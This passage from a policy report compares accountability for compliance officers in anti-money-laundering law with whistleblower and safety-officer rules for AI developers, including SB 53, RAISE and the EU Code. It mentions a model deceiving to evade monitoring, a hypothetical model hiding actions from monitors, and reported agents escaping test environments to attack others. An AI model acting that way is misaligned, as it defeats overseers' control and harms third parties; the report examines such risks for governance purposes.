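The chief executive's case took much longer. The FCA concluded that he had failed to oversee the reporting officer's function and give it adequate resources. It wanted to fine him but publicly censured him instead in November 2022, explaining that he was unlikely to pay and might not be able to travel to Britain to defend himself. The understaffed reporting officer therefore paid a fine, while the executive responsible for his resources did not. The FCA's reasons were specific to that case, but the outcome will probably still worry other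 reporting officers.

### Thomas Haider at MoneyGram

Thomas Haider had much more power than Smith. As chief compliance officer of MoneyGram, an American company that sends money between thousands of shops and other outlets, he oversaw its fraud and anti-money-laundering departments. He could also close an outlet over fraud, which most independent officers can't do.

In April 2007 MoneyGram's fraud department recommended closing a number of outlets in Canada. Its spreadsheets covered 49 outlets that accounted for about 58% of all reported fraud in MoneyGram transfers to Canada from September 2006 to February 2007. James Ugoh ran four of them, which had drawn 150 fraud reports and cost customers more than $300,000. The sales department resisted the closures, and Haider left the vast majority of the 49 outlets open, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York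 (*Acting Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Settlement Of Bank Secrecy Act Suit*). Sales had also objected to a general policy for disciplining high-fraud outlets, and MoneyGram did not adopt one while Haider worked there.

Haider had also organised the work so that the analysts who filed suspicious activity reports with the government generally did not see the fraud department's figures on which outlets had attracted dozens of complaints.

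American law requires the company to file these reports, but officers and employees can face penalties for wilful breaches. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that receives the reports, pursued Haider personally. In December 2014 it imposed a $1 million civil penalty on him (FinCEN, 2014), and the government sued to enforce the penalty and to bar him from the financial industry. In January 2016 the court refused his request to dismiss the case.

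The two sides settled in May 2017, nine years after the events. Haider paid $250,000 and accepted a three-year ban from compliance work at money transmitters operating in the United States, much narrower than the ban the government had sought. Sidley's *Former CCO of MoneyGram Settles* (2017) sets out the detailed admissions he also made. These are more useful to other compliance officers than the size of the penalty because they identify what he had the authority to do but didn't. However, the two sides negotiated the wording, and no court tested how free he really was to overrule the sales department.

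### Defensive reporting

A harsh penalty for failing to report can also produce too many reports. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, the economist Előd Takáts (2006) modelled a bank that is fined for not reporting a payment that later turns out to be laundering, but not for reporting an innocent one. The bank is never certain which payments are criminal, and a short report can't convey everything it knows, so the government mainly learns whether the bank reported a payment.

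Let *q* be the probability that a payment is laundering, *I* the chance that the government will discover this without a report, *F* the fine and *c* the cost of reporting. The bank reports whenever

*q* × *I* × *F* > *c*.

As the fine rises, the bank finds it worthwhile to report payments that look less and less suspicious.

A hypothetical bank handles 1,000 payments, 10 of which are laundering. Its checks flag 90% of the criminal payments and wrongly flag 10% of the innocent ones. That makes 108 flagged payments, of which 9 are criminal, and 892 unflagged, of which 1 is criminal. A report costs £50, and the government has a 10% chance of catching laundering the bank did not report. The table leaves out the cost of the checks.

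| Fine for a missed report | What the bank reports | Number of reports | Share that are laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below £6,000 | Nothing | 0 | – |
| £6,000 to £446,000 | Flagged payments | 108 | 1 in 12 |
| Above £446,000 | Every payment | 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

With the highest fines, the bank reports every payment, including all ten criminal ones. The reports then don't help the police find the criminal payments, because 1 in 100 reported payments is criminal, the same share as among all payments. In Takáts's model, society is then worse off than with no fines at all, because the bank has spent money on checks and paperwork that help nobody.

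The cost of the checks narrows the useful range of fines, because a bank can also save money by not checking. In this example, if checking a payment costs more than £396, any fine large enough to make the bank check will also make it report everything. Takáts suggested lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report, to discourage the weakest reports. He also argued that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government would investigate more and be more likely to discover a missed report, which would make the old fine excessive.

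Takáts found support in American figures. Fines and reports had risen, especially after the Patriot Act of 2001, while money laundering prosecutions had fallen. But law enforcement had new priorities after the attacks of September 2001, so the fall in prosecutions may have had little to do with the quality of reports.

Better evidence from Italy points the other way. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at banks that had not been inspected. Inspections led banks to file more reports, particularly when the authorities followed up with action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is compatible with the model, in which a stronger threat improves reporting up to a certain point, which the Italian banks may not have reached.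 An inspector can also ask why a bank reported a payment, whereas the fines in the model punish only failures to report.

The model concerns a bank, but personal liability probably makes the problem worse. An officer risks a criminal record if she fails to make a required report, while the firm pays for unnecessary ones, so an officer who thinks only of her own position will report almost anything a colleague sends her.

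### What happens to the reports

The National Crime Agency received 866,616 suspicious activity reports in the year to March 2025, or nearly 2,400 a day, according to its *SARs Annual Report Annexes*. This was below the peak of roughly 901,000 in 2021–22 reported in The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*. Banks and similar firms sent most of the reports. The new reporting system recorded only 3,392 from the legal sector, perhaps partly because the Act exempts information that lawyers receive in privileged circumstances.

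The clearest results come from the 57,666 requests for consent, which made up about 7% of all reports. According to the Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026), these requests led to 2,048 successful orders to freeze, restrain or confiscate money, about one for every 28 requests. They denied suspected criminals £382.6 million, up 59% in a year. The association takes the rise as a sign that quality matters more than quantity, but a few large cases or more investigators could also explain it.

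When a bank requests consent, it has to delay the payment and put up with an angry customer. This burden works somewhat like the fee that Takáts proposed. An ordinary report carries no such burden, and the headline figures don't show how many of the other 809,000 or so reports helped an investigation. Police can search reports long after they arrive, so one that leads nowhere this year may still be useful later. The UK government's *Economic Crime Plan 2 outcomes progress report* gives a partial measure of how useful the reports are. It found that suspicious activity reports had helped the authorities deny criminals £230.4 million in the year ending 2023, or 36% of the value of all assets denied that year.

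### The EU's two posts

The European Union's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation divides the work between two people. It applies from 10 July 2027, or from 10 July 2029 for football clubs and agents.

The first is a compliance manager, who must be a member of the firm's management body. This accountable manager must make sure that the firm's controls match its risks and have enough staff and money. The second is a compliance officer, who runs the controls from day to day and reports suspicious transactions to the national authority. The officer must be able to reach the management body directly and independently. The firm must protect the officer from retaliation and make sure that its commercial interests do not unduly influence the officer's decisions. If it removes the officer, it must notify its supervisor and state whether the removal was related to the officer's duties under the regulation.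 The officer can also give the supervisor their own account.

This arrangement deals with much of what went wrong at Sonali Bank. A named member of management would have been responsible for Smith's staffing from the start, so the regulator would not have had to work out afterwards who should have provided the staff. The rule on commercial influence addresses the pressure that MoneyGram's sales department put on Haider, although a firm can easily break such a rule without leaving evidence. Unlike British law, the regulation does not itself make the officer's failure to report a crime.

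It also lets one person hold both posts if the size and nature of the firm's business justify it. A bank as small as Sonali's British arm might qualify, and its compliance officer would then be responsible for ensuring that he had enough staff himself.

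## Anonymous internal reporting under California's SB 53

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, but the requirement, in section 1107.1 of the state's Labor Code, does not specify an officer to run it. British money laundering law, by contrast, makes a named officer accountable for handling each reported suspicion.

### What section 1107.1 requires

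The duty applies to large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both tests, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* by the research organisation Institute for Law and AI. Developers rarely publish how much computing they use, so others may have met them too.

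Only covered employees have a right to use the channel. They are the employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the company to give them a "reasonable internal process" that works as follows:

- The employee can report anonymously if he or she believes in good faith that a catastrophic risk from the company's work poses a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, or that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules.
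- The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and on what it has done in response.
- The company must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors at least once each quarter. If a disclosure accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, this duty does not apply to that person.

The monthly update is a good feature because without it, an employee could not tell whether the company was still investigating a report or had discarded it. An employee who finds the update inadequate can decide to take the report to the state.

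Other parts of the section protect employees who speak up, and they apply to all frontier developers, whatever their revenue. A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting such a danger or violation to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It also may not use a contract to prevent such reports. If an employee sues and shows that reporting probably contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action without the report. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues.

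### Catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
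- carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful federal government activity and information that people could easily find elsewhere. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

A critical safety incident is one of four events. The first is unauthorised access to, or alteration or theft of, a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), if this causes death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The third is loss of control of a model, if this causes death or injury. The fourth is deception by a model to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, but only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside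 a test designed to provoke it. Deception is the only one of the four that a company may have to report before anyone has been harmed.

The Labor Code uses a slightly wider version of this definition to decide which employees are covered. Its version includes thefts of model weights that damage property without hurting anyone. An engineer who guards the weights is therefore probably covered, although the company might not have to report such a theft to the state.

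SB 53's deadlines for reporting a critical safety incident to the authorities are much shorter than its deadline for showing the board an internal disclosure.

| Information | Who must receive it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours after discovery |
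| Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments for models used inside the company | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets |
| Progress on an internal disclosure | The employee who made it | Monthly |
| Internal disclosures and the company's responses | Officers and directors | At least once each quarter |

A company that reports an emergency to the police must still report it to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

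The attorney general can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report an incident, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own published safety framework. Those penalties do not cover the reporting channel requirement, which is in a different code. For breaches of the whistleblower rules, LawAI puts the maximum state fine at $10,000, which is 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to run a channel. A developer that describes the channel in its safety framework but fails to run one might face the larger penalty.

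### One concern on its way to the board

Suppose Maya, an engineer, tests models for a large developer. On Monday 11 January 2027, she finds that a model the company already uses internally has been hiding some of its actions from the monitoring software. Her manager thinks this is a bug, but Maya thinks the model could carry out a major cyberattack before anyone noticed. She submits an anonymous report that evening.

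Section 1107.1 does not specify who receives the anonymous reports. The recipient could be a company lawyer, someone in human resources, an outside hotline firm or the executive who wants to use the model more widely. LawAI points out that in-house lawyers owe their duty to the company, not to the person reporting, and that employees may keep quiet if the channel is run by an executive they might need to complain about. Some of these recipients also could not tell whether a report described a monitoring bug or a dangerous model.

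The recipient's first decision may be urgent because, if Maya is right, the incident could be the kind of deception that the company must report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of "discovering" it. SB 53 does not define discovery. The deadline is 26 January if the company discovered the incident when her report arrived, but the 15 days may not start for months if discovery requires somebody senior to agree with her. American nuclear regulation at least ties discovery to a particular document, although managers can delay writing it.

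Maya should get her first update by about 11 February. The company needs a way to send it without knowing who she is. Commercial hotlines usually do this with a case number and a password. The law does not require such a system, or any particular kind of security. Answering follow-up questions can also give her away, because each detail narrows the list of people who could have written the report. If six engineers ran the test and one of them had already argued with the manager, people could guess who wrote the report without tracing it.

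LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly bar companies from trying to identify the person who made a report. When Jes Staley tried to identify a whistleblower at Barclays, regulators fined him for breaching a general duty to act with care. SB 53 places no equivalent duty on AI executives.

Maya's legal protection is also less certain than her right to use the channel. She can use it if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but to sue for retaliation under section 1107.1 she needs "reasonable cause" for that belief. LawAI gives the example of an employee who reports honestly but on weak evidence, and whose employer then identifies and punishes her. She has no claim under the section, even though she used the channel as the law intended. Maya would have to judge in advance whether a court would see a foreseeable risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, which even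 specialists would find hard to estimate.

SB 53 protects reports to certain people, and an outside hotline firm is not clearly one of them. A court might decide that a report through the official channel must be protected anyway, or that whoever handles it inside the company is a covered employee with authority to investigate. Including the channel in the list of recipients would have been safer.

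SB 53 then requires the company to share "the disclosures and responses" with its directors, which suggests that they should see Maya's own words. It does not specify who prepares the material or whether the company can shorten it. If someone reduces her four pages to "one concern about monitoring, engineering team investigating", the summary filters her report in the way the channel was supposed to avoid, and the directors cannot know what they missed.

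They may also see it late. A company that shares its disclosures on the last day of each quarter would show them Maya's report on 31 March, 79 days after she submitted it. If the company had shared the previous batch in the first week of January, it could arguably wait until 30 June, 170 days after she submitted the report, and still have shared disclosures once in each calendar quarter. The company could tell the board the same evening, but the law contains no faster route for an urgent report.

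When the directors do receive the report, section 1107.1 does not require them to discuss it, question anyone or reply. The rule on accused executives is also limited. If Maya writes that the head of research ordered her team to ignore the result, the company no longer has to share the report with him, but it still can. The law also doesn't remove him from the investigation. If she criticises his decision without accusing him of wrongdoing, he gets the report along with the other officers.

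### Who can report, and about what

The channel kept its main features through the legislative process, but fewer people could use it by the end. In April 2025, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) described a version that already had monthly updates and quarterly sharing with directors and was open to all employees of covered developers. A later version also protected contractors. The Assembly committee lists the removal of contractors among the changes made to answer opponents' concerns, along with a cut in the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reported that an expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties.

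LawAI considers the exclusion of contractors a particularly serious limit because AI companies often use them for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, make a similar point about outside evaluation organisations, which lost their protection at the last minute. A developer can use a non-disclosure agreement to stop an evaluator from taking a concern to the board or a regulator. Both sets of critics think a lawyer might persuade a court to treat some long-term contractors as employees, but few people would want to risk their careers on that argument.

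LawAI also objects to how much danger an employee must show. A risk of 49 deaths does not qualify, nor does a risk of hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. A cyberattack of any size falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk if a person directs the model to commit it. Luskin (2025) argues in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that companies will fight over each of these qualifications in court, making cases slow and expensive.

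There are some good answers to SB 53's critics. California's general whistleblower law protected employees only when they reported something illegal, so an engineer at an AI company who reported a serious but lawful danger had no protection. SB 53 now protects covered employees who report such dangers. Limiting this right to people who work on safety should also produce better-informed reports, as LawAI, one of the critics, acknowledges.

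The general law still protects any other employee who reports a violation of law, including a violation of the new duties SB 53 places on companies. A salesperson who learns that the company lied about a safety test, ignored its own framework or failed to report an incident can tell the attorney general. LawAI thinks these employees would probably also be protected if they reported through the internal channel, although the company might not give them access to it.

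A company that retaliates risks a lawsuit as well as the small fines. LawAI expects an employee who wins to receive damages. Luskin is less sure, because section 1107.1 mentions legal fees and court orders but does not specify back pay or compensation. She suggests that California's older rules on wrongful dismissal may give AI employees a better claim.

The best reason to limit who can report is to avoid receiving many weak reports. This is less convincing for outside evaluators, who may be the only people to have seen a particular test result. A second route to the board does not help if the person who noticed the problem cannot use it. Limiting access to a smaller group also makes it easier to guess who wrote an anonymous report.

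### Do internal channels work?

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires public companies in the United States to give employees a confidential, anonymous way to raise concerns about accounting and auditing. Under Section 301, the audit committee of a listed company's board must set up this channel as part of its procedures for handling such complaints.

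This law settles the question that SB 53 leaves open by making an audit committee of independent directors responsible for the procedures, even if a hotline firm answers the phone. The procedures are also open to every employee. In other respects the older law requires less than SB 53, since it covers only accounting and auditing and doesn't require monthly updates or a quarterly report.

The best evidence on how companies use such channels comes from a 2020 paper by accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*. It studied more than a million reports from the records of NAVEX, a large hotline provider. Companies whose employees used the system more later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. A one-standard-deviation increase in use, roughly the gap between an average company and a fairly heavy user, was associated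 with an estimated 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less in settlements over the next three years.

This finding gives boards a reason not to treat a rise in reports as bad news, but it is weaker evidence that hotlines prevent harm. A well-run company may get sued less and also receive more reports because its staff are treated fairly and trust the hotline. All the companies in the data had a hotline, so the comparison between heavy and light use doesn't show the effect of having one. Most hotline reports concern personnel matters, and a channel that handles bullying complaints well might still mishandle a technical warning about a model.

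Wells Fargo shows that a reporting channel can exist and still fail. The bank had an ethics hotline while its branch staff were opening accounts that customers had not asked for. In 2017 the US Department of Labor ordered the bank to reinstate a manager and pay him about $5.4 million. He had lost his job in 2010 after reporting to his superiors and the hotline that he suspected two bankers who worked for him of fraud. The bank contested the order. Employees who saw him lose his job after reporting would have had reason to distrust the hotline, whatever the bank's notices said about it.

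### What AI developers have published

SB 53 requires frontier developers to tell covered employees about their rights, either through a permanent notice at work or in writing once a year. It doesn't require developers to publish their reporting policies, so outsiders often cannot find out who receives a report or what happens next.

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. Earlier that year, journalists had revealed that departing employees risked losing their vested shares if they didn't sign agreements not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped those terms after the reports. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven leading developers to have published its full whistleblowing policy.

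Anthropic described part of its process in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework. Staff could anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to a designated officer, and the company promised a way to take complaints about that officer to the board. This answers two of the questions SB 53 leaves open, although the process covered breaches of Anthropic's own policy, not every danger an employee might see.

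Publishing a policy does not mean employees know what is in it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports people who raise concerns about AI, has proposed that companies test a random sample of staff. A company might pass if 90% of them correctly answered at least 80% of the questions about their rights and options. The test would be cheap, and it would measure whether staff understand the policy, which an email acknowledgement does not.

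There are no official figures yet on how often employees use the SB 53 channels. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish a yearly report with anonymised information about reports from covered employees, but it will cover only reports the attorney general has reviewed. Concerns that a company settles or buries internally will not appear. Requiring companies to disclose how many reports they received, how many they upheld and how long each took would fill this gap without revealing what anyone wrote.

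### Going outside the company

A covered employee can call the attorney general's whistleblower hotline or go to a federal authority without trying the internal channel first. Luskin notes that it is unclear whether a member of Congress would count as a federal authority. Anyone can also report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but the office is required to review only developers' reports and can choose whether to review others.

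LawAI criticises the external reporting routes for having no anonymity or confidentiality requirement. This is slightly too harsh, because existing law requires the attorney general's office to keep a hotline caller's identity confidential during the initial review. It is unclear whether this protection continues after that review, when an investigator may need to ask the company questions that only one employee's report could have prompted.

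It is also unclear what the state would do with a warning. LawAI observes that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law. Ganz and Koch cite a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded, in which every respondent from a frontier AI company had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. People who answer a whistleblower group's survey may be more sceptical than their colleagues, but a unanimous result is still hard to dismiss. The attorney general's office has said it is hiring an AI expert.

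Some employees have options outside SB 53. New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors and protects reports of serious danger to even one person, according to LawAI. The European Union's AI Office has opened a reporting channel, and Ganz and Koch suggest that Americans might use it if they cannot find a competent office in the United States. SB 53 does not explicitly protect employees who go to the press or the public, even in an emergency.

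A pending federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further than California's law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report in good faith, internally or externally, and it sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* says the bill would cover failures to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. According to Luskin, it would also set out full remedies and ban forced private arbitration of these disputes, which SB 53 allows. The bill would make reporting safer, but a law against retaliation doesn't ensure that anyone inside the company reads the report.

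### The November 2026 recommendations

California began to reconsider SB 53 less than a year after it took effect. In September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that he wanted companies to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents" because the existing definition set a high bar. That definition requires death or injury, and an agent can break into another company's computers without causing either.

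The state published its proposals on 18 November, the same week California's attorney general sued OpenAI over attacks by its agents. The proposals would extend whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees, widen the range of incidents that companies must report, and cut the normal reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. They would also let state officials order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency.

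Covering contractors would address LawAI's main complaint about who can speak. Adding former employees is also valuable because they no longer fear dismissal, although a company may still threaten to sue them or hold shares they want to sell. The effect will depend largely on whether contractors can use the internal channel or are only protected when they report elsewhere.

The 48-hour deadline would bring the report from Maya's company forward from 26 January to 13 January, if her submission counted as discovery. The shorter deadline would make the definition of discovery matter even more than it does now, because a company could gain weeks by treating a warning as unconfirmed. The shutdown power would give the state a way to act on a serious warning. Neither change would by itself shorten the wait before directors see an internal disclosure or make a named person responsible for the channel.

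These are still recommendations. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation. He named incident reporting and shutdown powers as his priorities, so the whistleblower proposals may need another advocate.

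## AI laws and proposals that assign responsibility to named people or board committees

A year before SB 53, California legislators passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to make senior staff responsible for following the company's safety plan. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. New York passed a similar requirement in 2025 and repealed it before it took effect, so neither state requires a large AI developer to have a safety officer. The most detailed rules on who should be responsible are in a voluntary European code.

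### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Each developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol and make sure staff followed it, including by "designating senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". These people would also have monitored the protocol and reported on how it was working, but the bill did not specify to whom.

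Two other provisions would have strengthened the designation. From 2026, an outside auditor would have assessed each year whether the company had empowered the designated people in practice. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance for the state attorney general. The statement had to describe how the signer had checked compliance, including what they had read and what testing supported the conclusion. An executive who has to list the evidence is less likely to rely on an unchecked assurance, as Carlos Abarca did at TSB. An early draft exposed the signer to prosecution for perjury, but legislators removed this in August 2024 after industry objected.

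The signed statement was a limited line to the regulator, since it came once a year and from an executive who might not be the person responsible for compliance. The bill gave the designated staff no line to the board. Directors would have heard from employees and contractors through an anonymous channel, the forerunner of the one in SB 53.

In his veto message, Newsom criticized the bill for singling out the largest models and ignoring whether a system was used in a risky setting, but he did not object to designating senior staff.

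### How New York lost its senior personnel

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces that version, which required a large developer to implement a safety and security protocol before deploying a frontier model. The protocol had to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance".

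The developer had to publish the protocol but could black out parts of it, possibly including the names, to protect employees' privacy. State officials could ask for a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. They could have found out who was responsible that way, but that person did not have to tell them anything. The fine for breaking the transparency rules was up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

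Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, after legislators had agreed to amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. They replaced the whole text and removed the duty to designate senior personnel. The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer's published framework to describe how the developer is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". A company could satisfy this by describing a safety officer, a committee or regular meetings.

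The replaced version of New York's RAISE Act is still in circulation, so it is easy to get the law's requirements wrong. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, labels its copy of that version as enacted. The law firm A&O Shearman based its summary on the December text and warned readers that changes were coming. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* points out that the final Act also leaves out the whistleblower protections and outside audits that were in earlier drafts.

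New York may have dropped the duty for reasons unrelated to its merits. Developers wanted the same rules in both states, and California's SB 53 does not require a designated officer. Much of the new text follows SB 53 almost word for word, including the clause on internal governance practices. The law firm Morrison Foerster titled its alert *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

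From 1 January 2027, the final Act does require a large developer to give the state a named point of contact, with two substitutes, who is responsible for receiving official inquiries. This could help in an emergency, when officials need to know whom to call. But the contact only has to receive inquiries, so a developer could appoint a junior lawyer who knows nothing about its models.

If a company chooses to name a safety officer in its framework, that commitment becomes enforceable, because the company can be fined up to $1 million for a first failure to follow the framework and up to $3 million for later ones. The fines also give cautious lawyers a reason to keep the commitment vague.

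New York may be able to recover some of what it dropped from the RAISE Act. The office that will run the Act belongs to the state's Department of Financial Services, which already requires banks and insurers to appoint a chief information security officer. That officer must report to the board in writing at least once a year and sign the firm's annual compliance filing to the department, together with the firm's highest-ranking executive. The RAISE Act lets the new office consider further reporting and publication requirements, so the office could probably ask developers to disclose who is responsible for their frameworks. Ordering developers to create a post would be easier to challenge in court, because the legislature had just removed that duty.

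### Anthropic's responsible corporate officer

In July 2025, between the first RAISE vote and the passage of SB 53, Anthropic published an outline for a law, the *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*. It would require each large developer to write a "secure development framework" and identify in it "a primarily responsible corporate officer" for carrying it out. This is clearer than "senior personnel", which lets a company spread the responsibility among many executives. Developers would publish the framework on a public website and could redact it only to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, public safety or model security, grounds that would be hard to apply to an executive's name.

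The outline is only two pages long and gives the officer no powers and no direct line to the board or regulators. The company, rather than the officer, would have to confirm before each deployment that it had implemented its framework, and certify publicly that it was complying. The framework would have to describe how employees could raise concerns and how the company would protect them from retaliation.

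An attorney general could seek penalties for material violations, but the company would first have 30 days to fix them. That grace period is fair for a missing document but less suitable when a company has released a model without the tests it promised, because testing the model a month later does not undo what users have already done with it.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Independent experts drafted it to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". Commitment 8 requires "clear responsibilities" for these risks at every level of the company and divides the work into four parts.

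| Responsibility | What it involves | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A committee of the supervisory board, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or product |
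| Support and monitoring | Helping with and checking risk management, including carrying out risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run those activities |
| Assurance | Telling the supervisory board or independent body whether the safeguards are adequate | Someone such as the head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate |

The Code's structure is the three lines model from banking with a board committee above it. The owners are accountable managers, like the senior managers in UK finance. The executive in charge of support and monitoring is closer to an independent officer, because the Code bars that person from also running research or product development. The person responsible for assurance has a line to the board by definition, because the role is to report to it.

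Suppose the head of research wants to give a new model wider access to the company's computers. She is responsible for managing the risk. The chief risk officer assesses it separately and can object. If she overrules him, the head of internal audit should notice that the company did not follow its process and tell the board committee. The chief risk officer and the head of internal audit can therefore each raise a warning without going through her, but the company appoints both and can dismiss them. The Code does not restrict their dismissal or set a deadline for telling the committee about a disagreement.

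A company that follows the table's last column is presumed to have met this part of the Code, but another division of responsibilities may be acceptable if it suits the company's structure. Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements, such as giving oversight to one member of the supervisory board.

The Code is more specific about resources than most laws on designated officers. Management must oversee the provision of staff, money, access to information and computing power to everyone with responsibility for risk. Computing power may matter most, because an AI safety team often has to run a model thousands of times to find out what it can do, and it competes with the product teams for chips. An officer with a large budget but no chips would be as badly placed as the overstretched Steven Smith was at Sonali Bank.

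On staff who raise concerns, the Code asks companies to promote a "healthy risk culture" and gives examples of what would indicate one:

- leaders allow staff to challenge decisions about risk;
- anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so;
- staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report;
- the company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year;
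- it does not retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

The surveys are a good idea, because a lack of reports can mean either that nothing is wrong or that nobody trusts the reporting channel. But these are examples, and a company could arguably satisfy the Code without meeting all of them.

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to run an internal reporting channel and designate an impartial person or department to follow up on reports. The recipient must acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. The directive protects contractors as well as employees, and it has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. SB 53 requires more frequent updates but doesn't require companies to designate anyone to handle reports.

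### Signatories and legal weight

Companies that had signed the Code by August 2025 included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

Following the Code is a voluntary way for signatories to show that they comply with the Act, which is binding. The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that do not sign the Code must demonstrate compliance in some other way. A signatory that ignored Commitment 8 would not automatically face a fine, because the Act itself does not require a chief risk officer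 or a board committee, but it could no longer rely on the Code to show that it complies.

None of the four roles has a direct line to the regulator. Instead, the company sends the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, an unredacted copy of its safety framework, including how it has allocated responsibility. The company must also report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. If the executives agree that something is not a serious incident, the head of internal audit can tell the board but has no duty to tell the AI Office.

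The EU's AI Act requires a developer based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside it, which can be a person or a company. The representative keeps documents for the authorities and answers their questions. Under Article 54, if it has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why. This gives the representative a strong link to the regulator, but its position is weak because it mainly sees documents that the developer supplies, may be one of the developer's own subsidiaries, and has no power to correct a problem before resigning over it.

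### The FRONTIER Act

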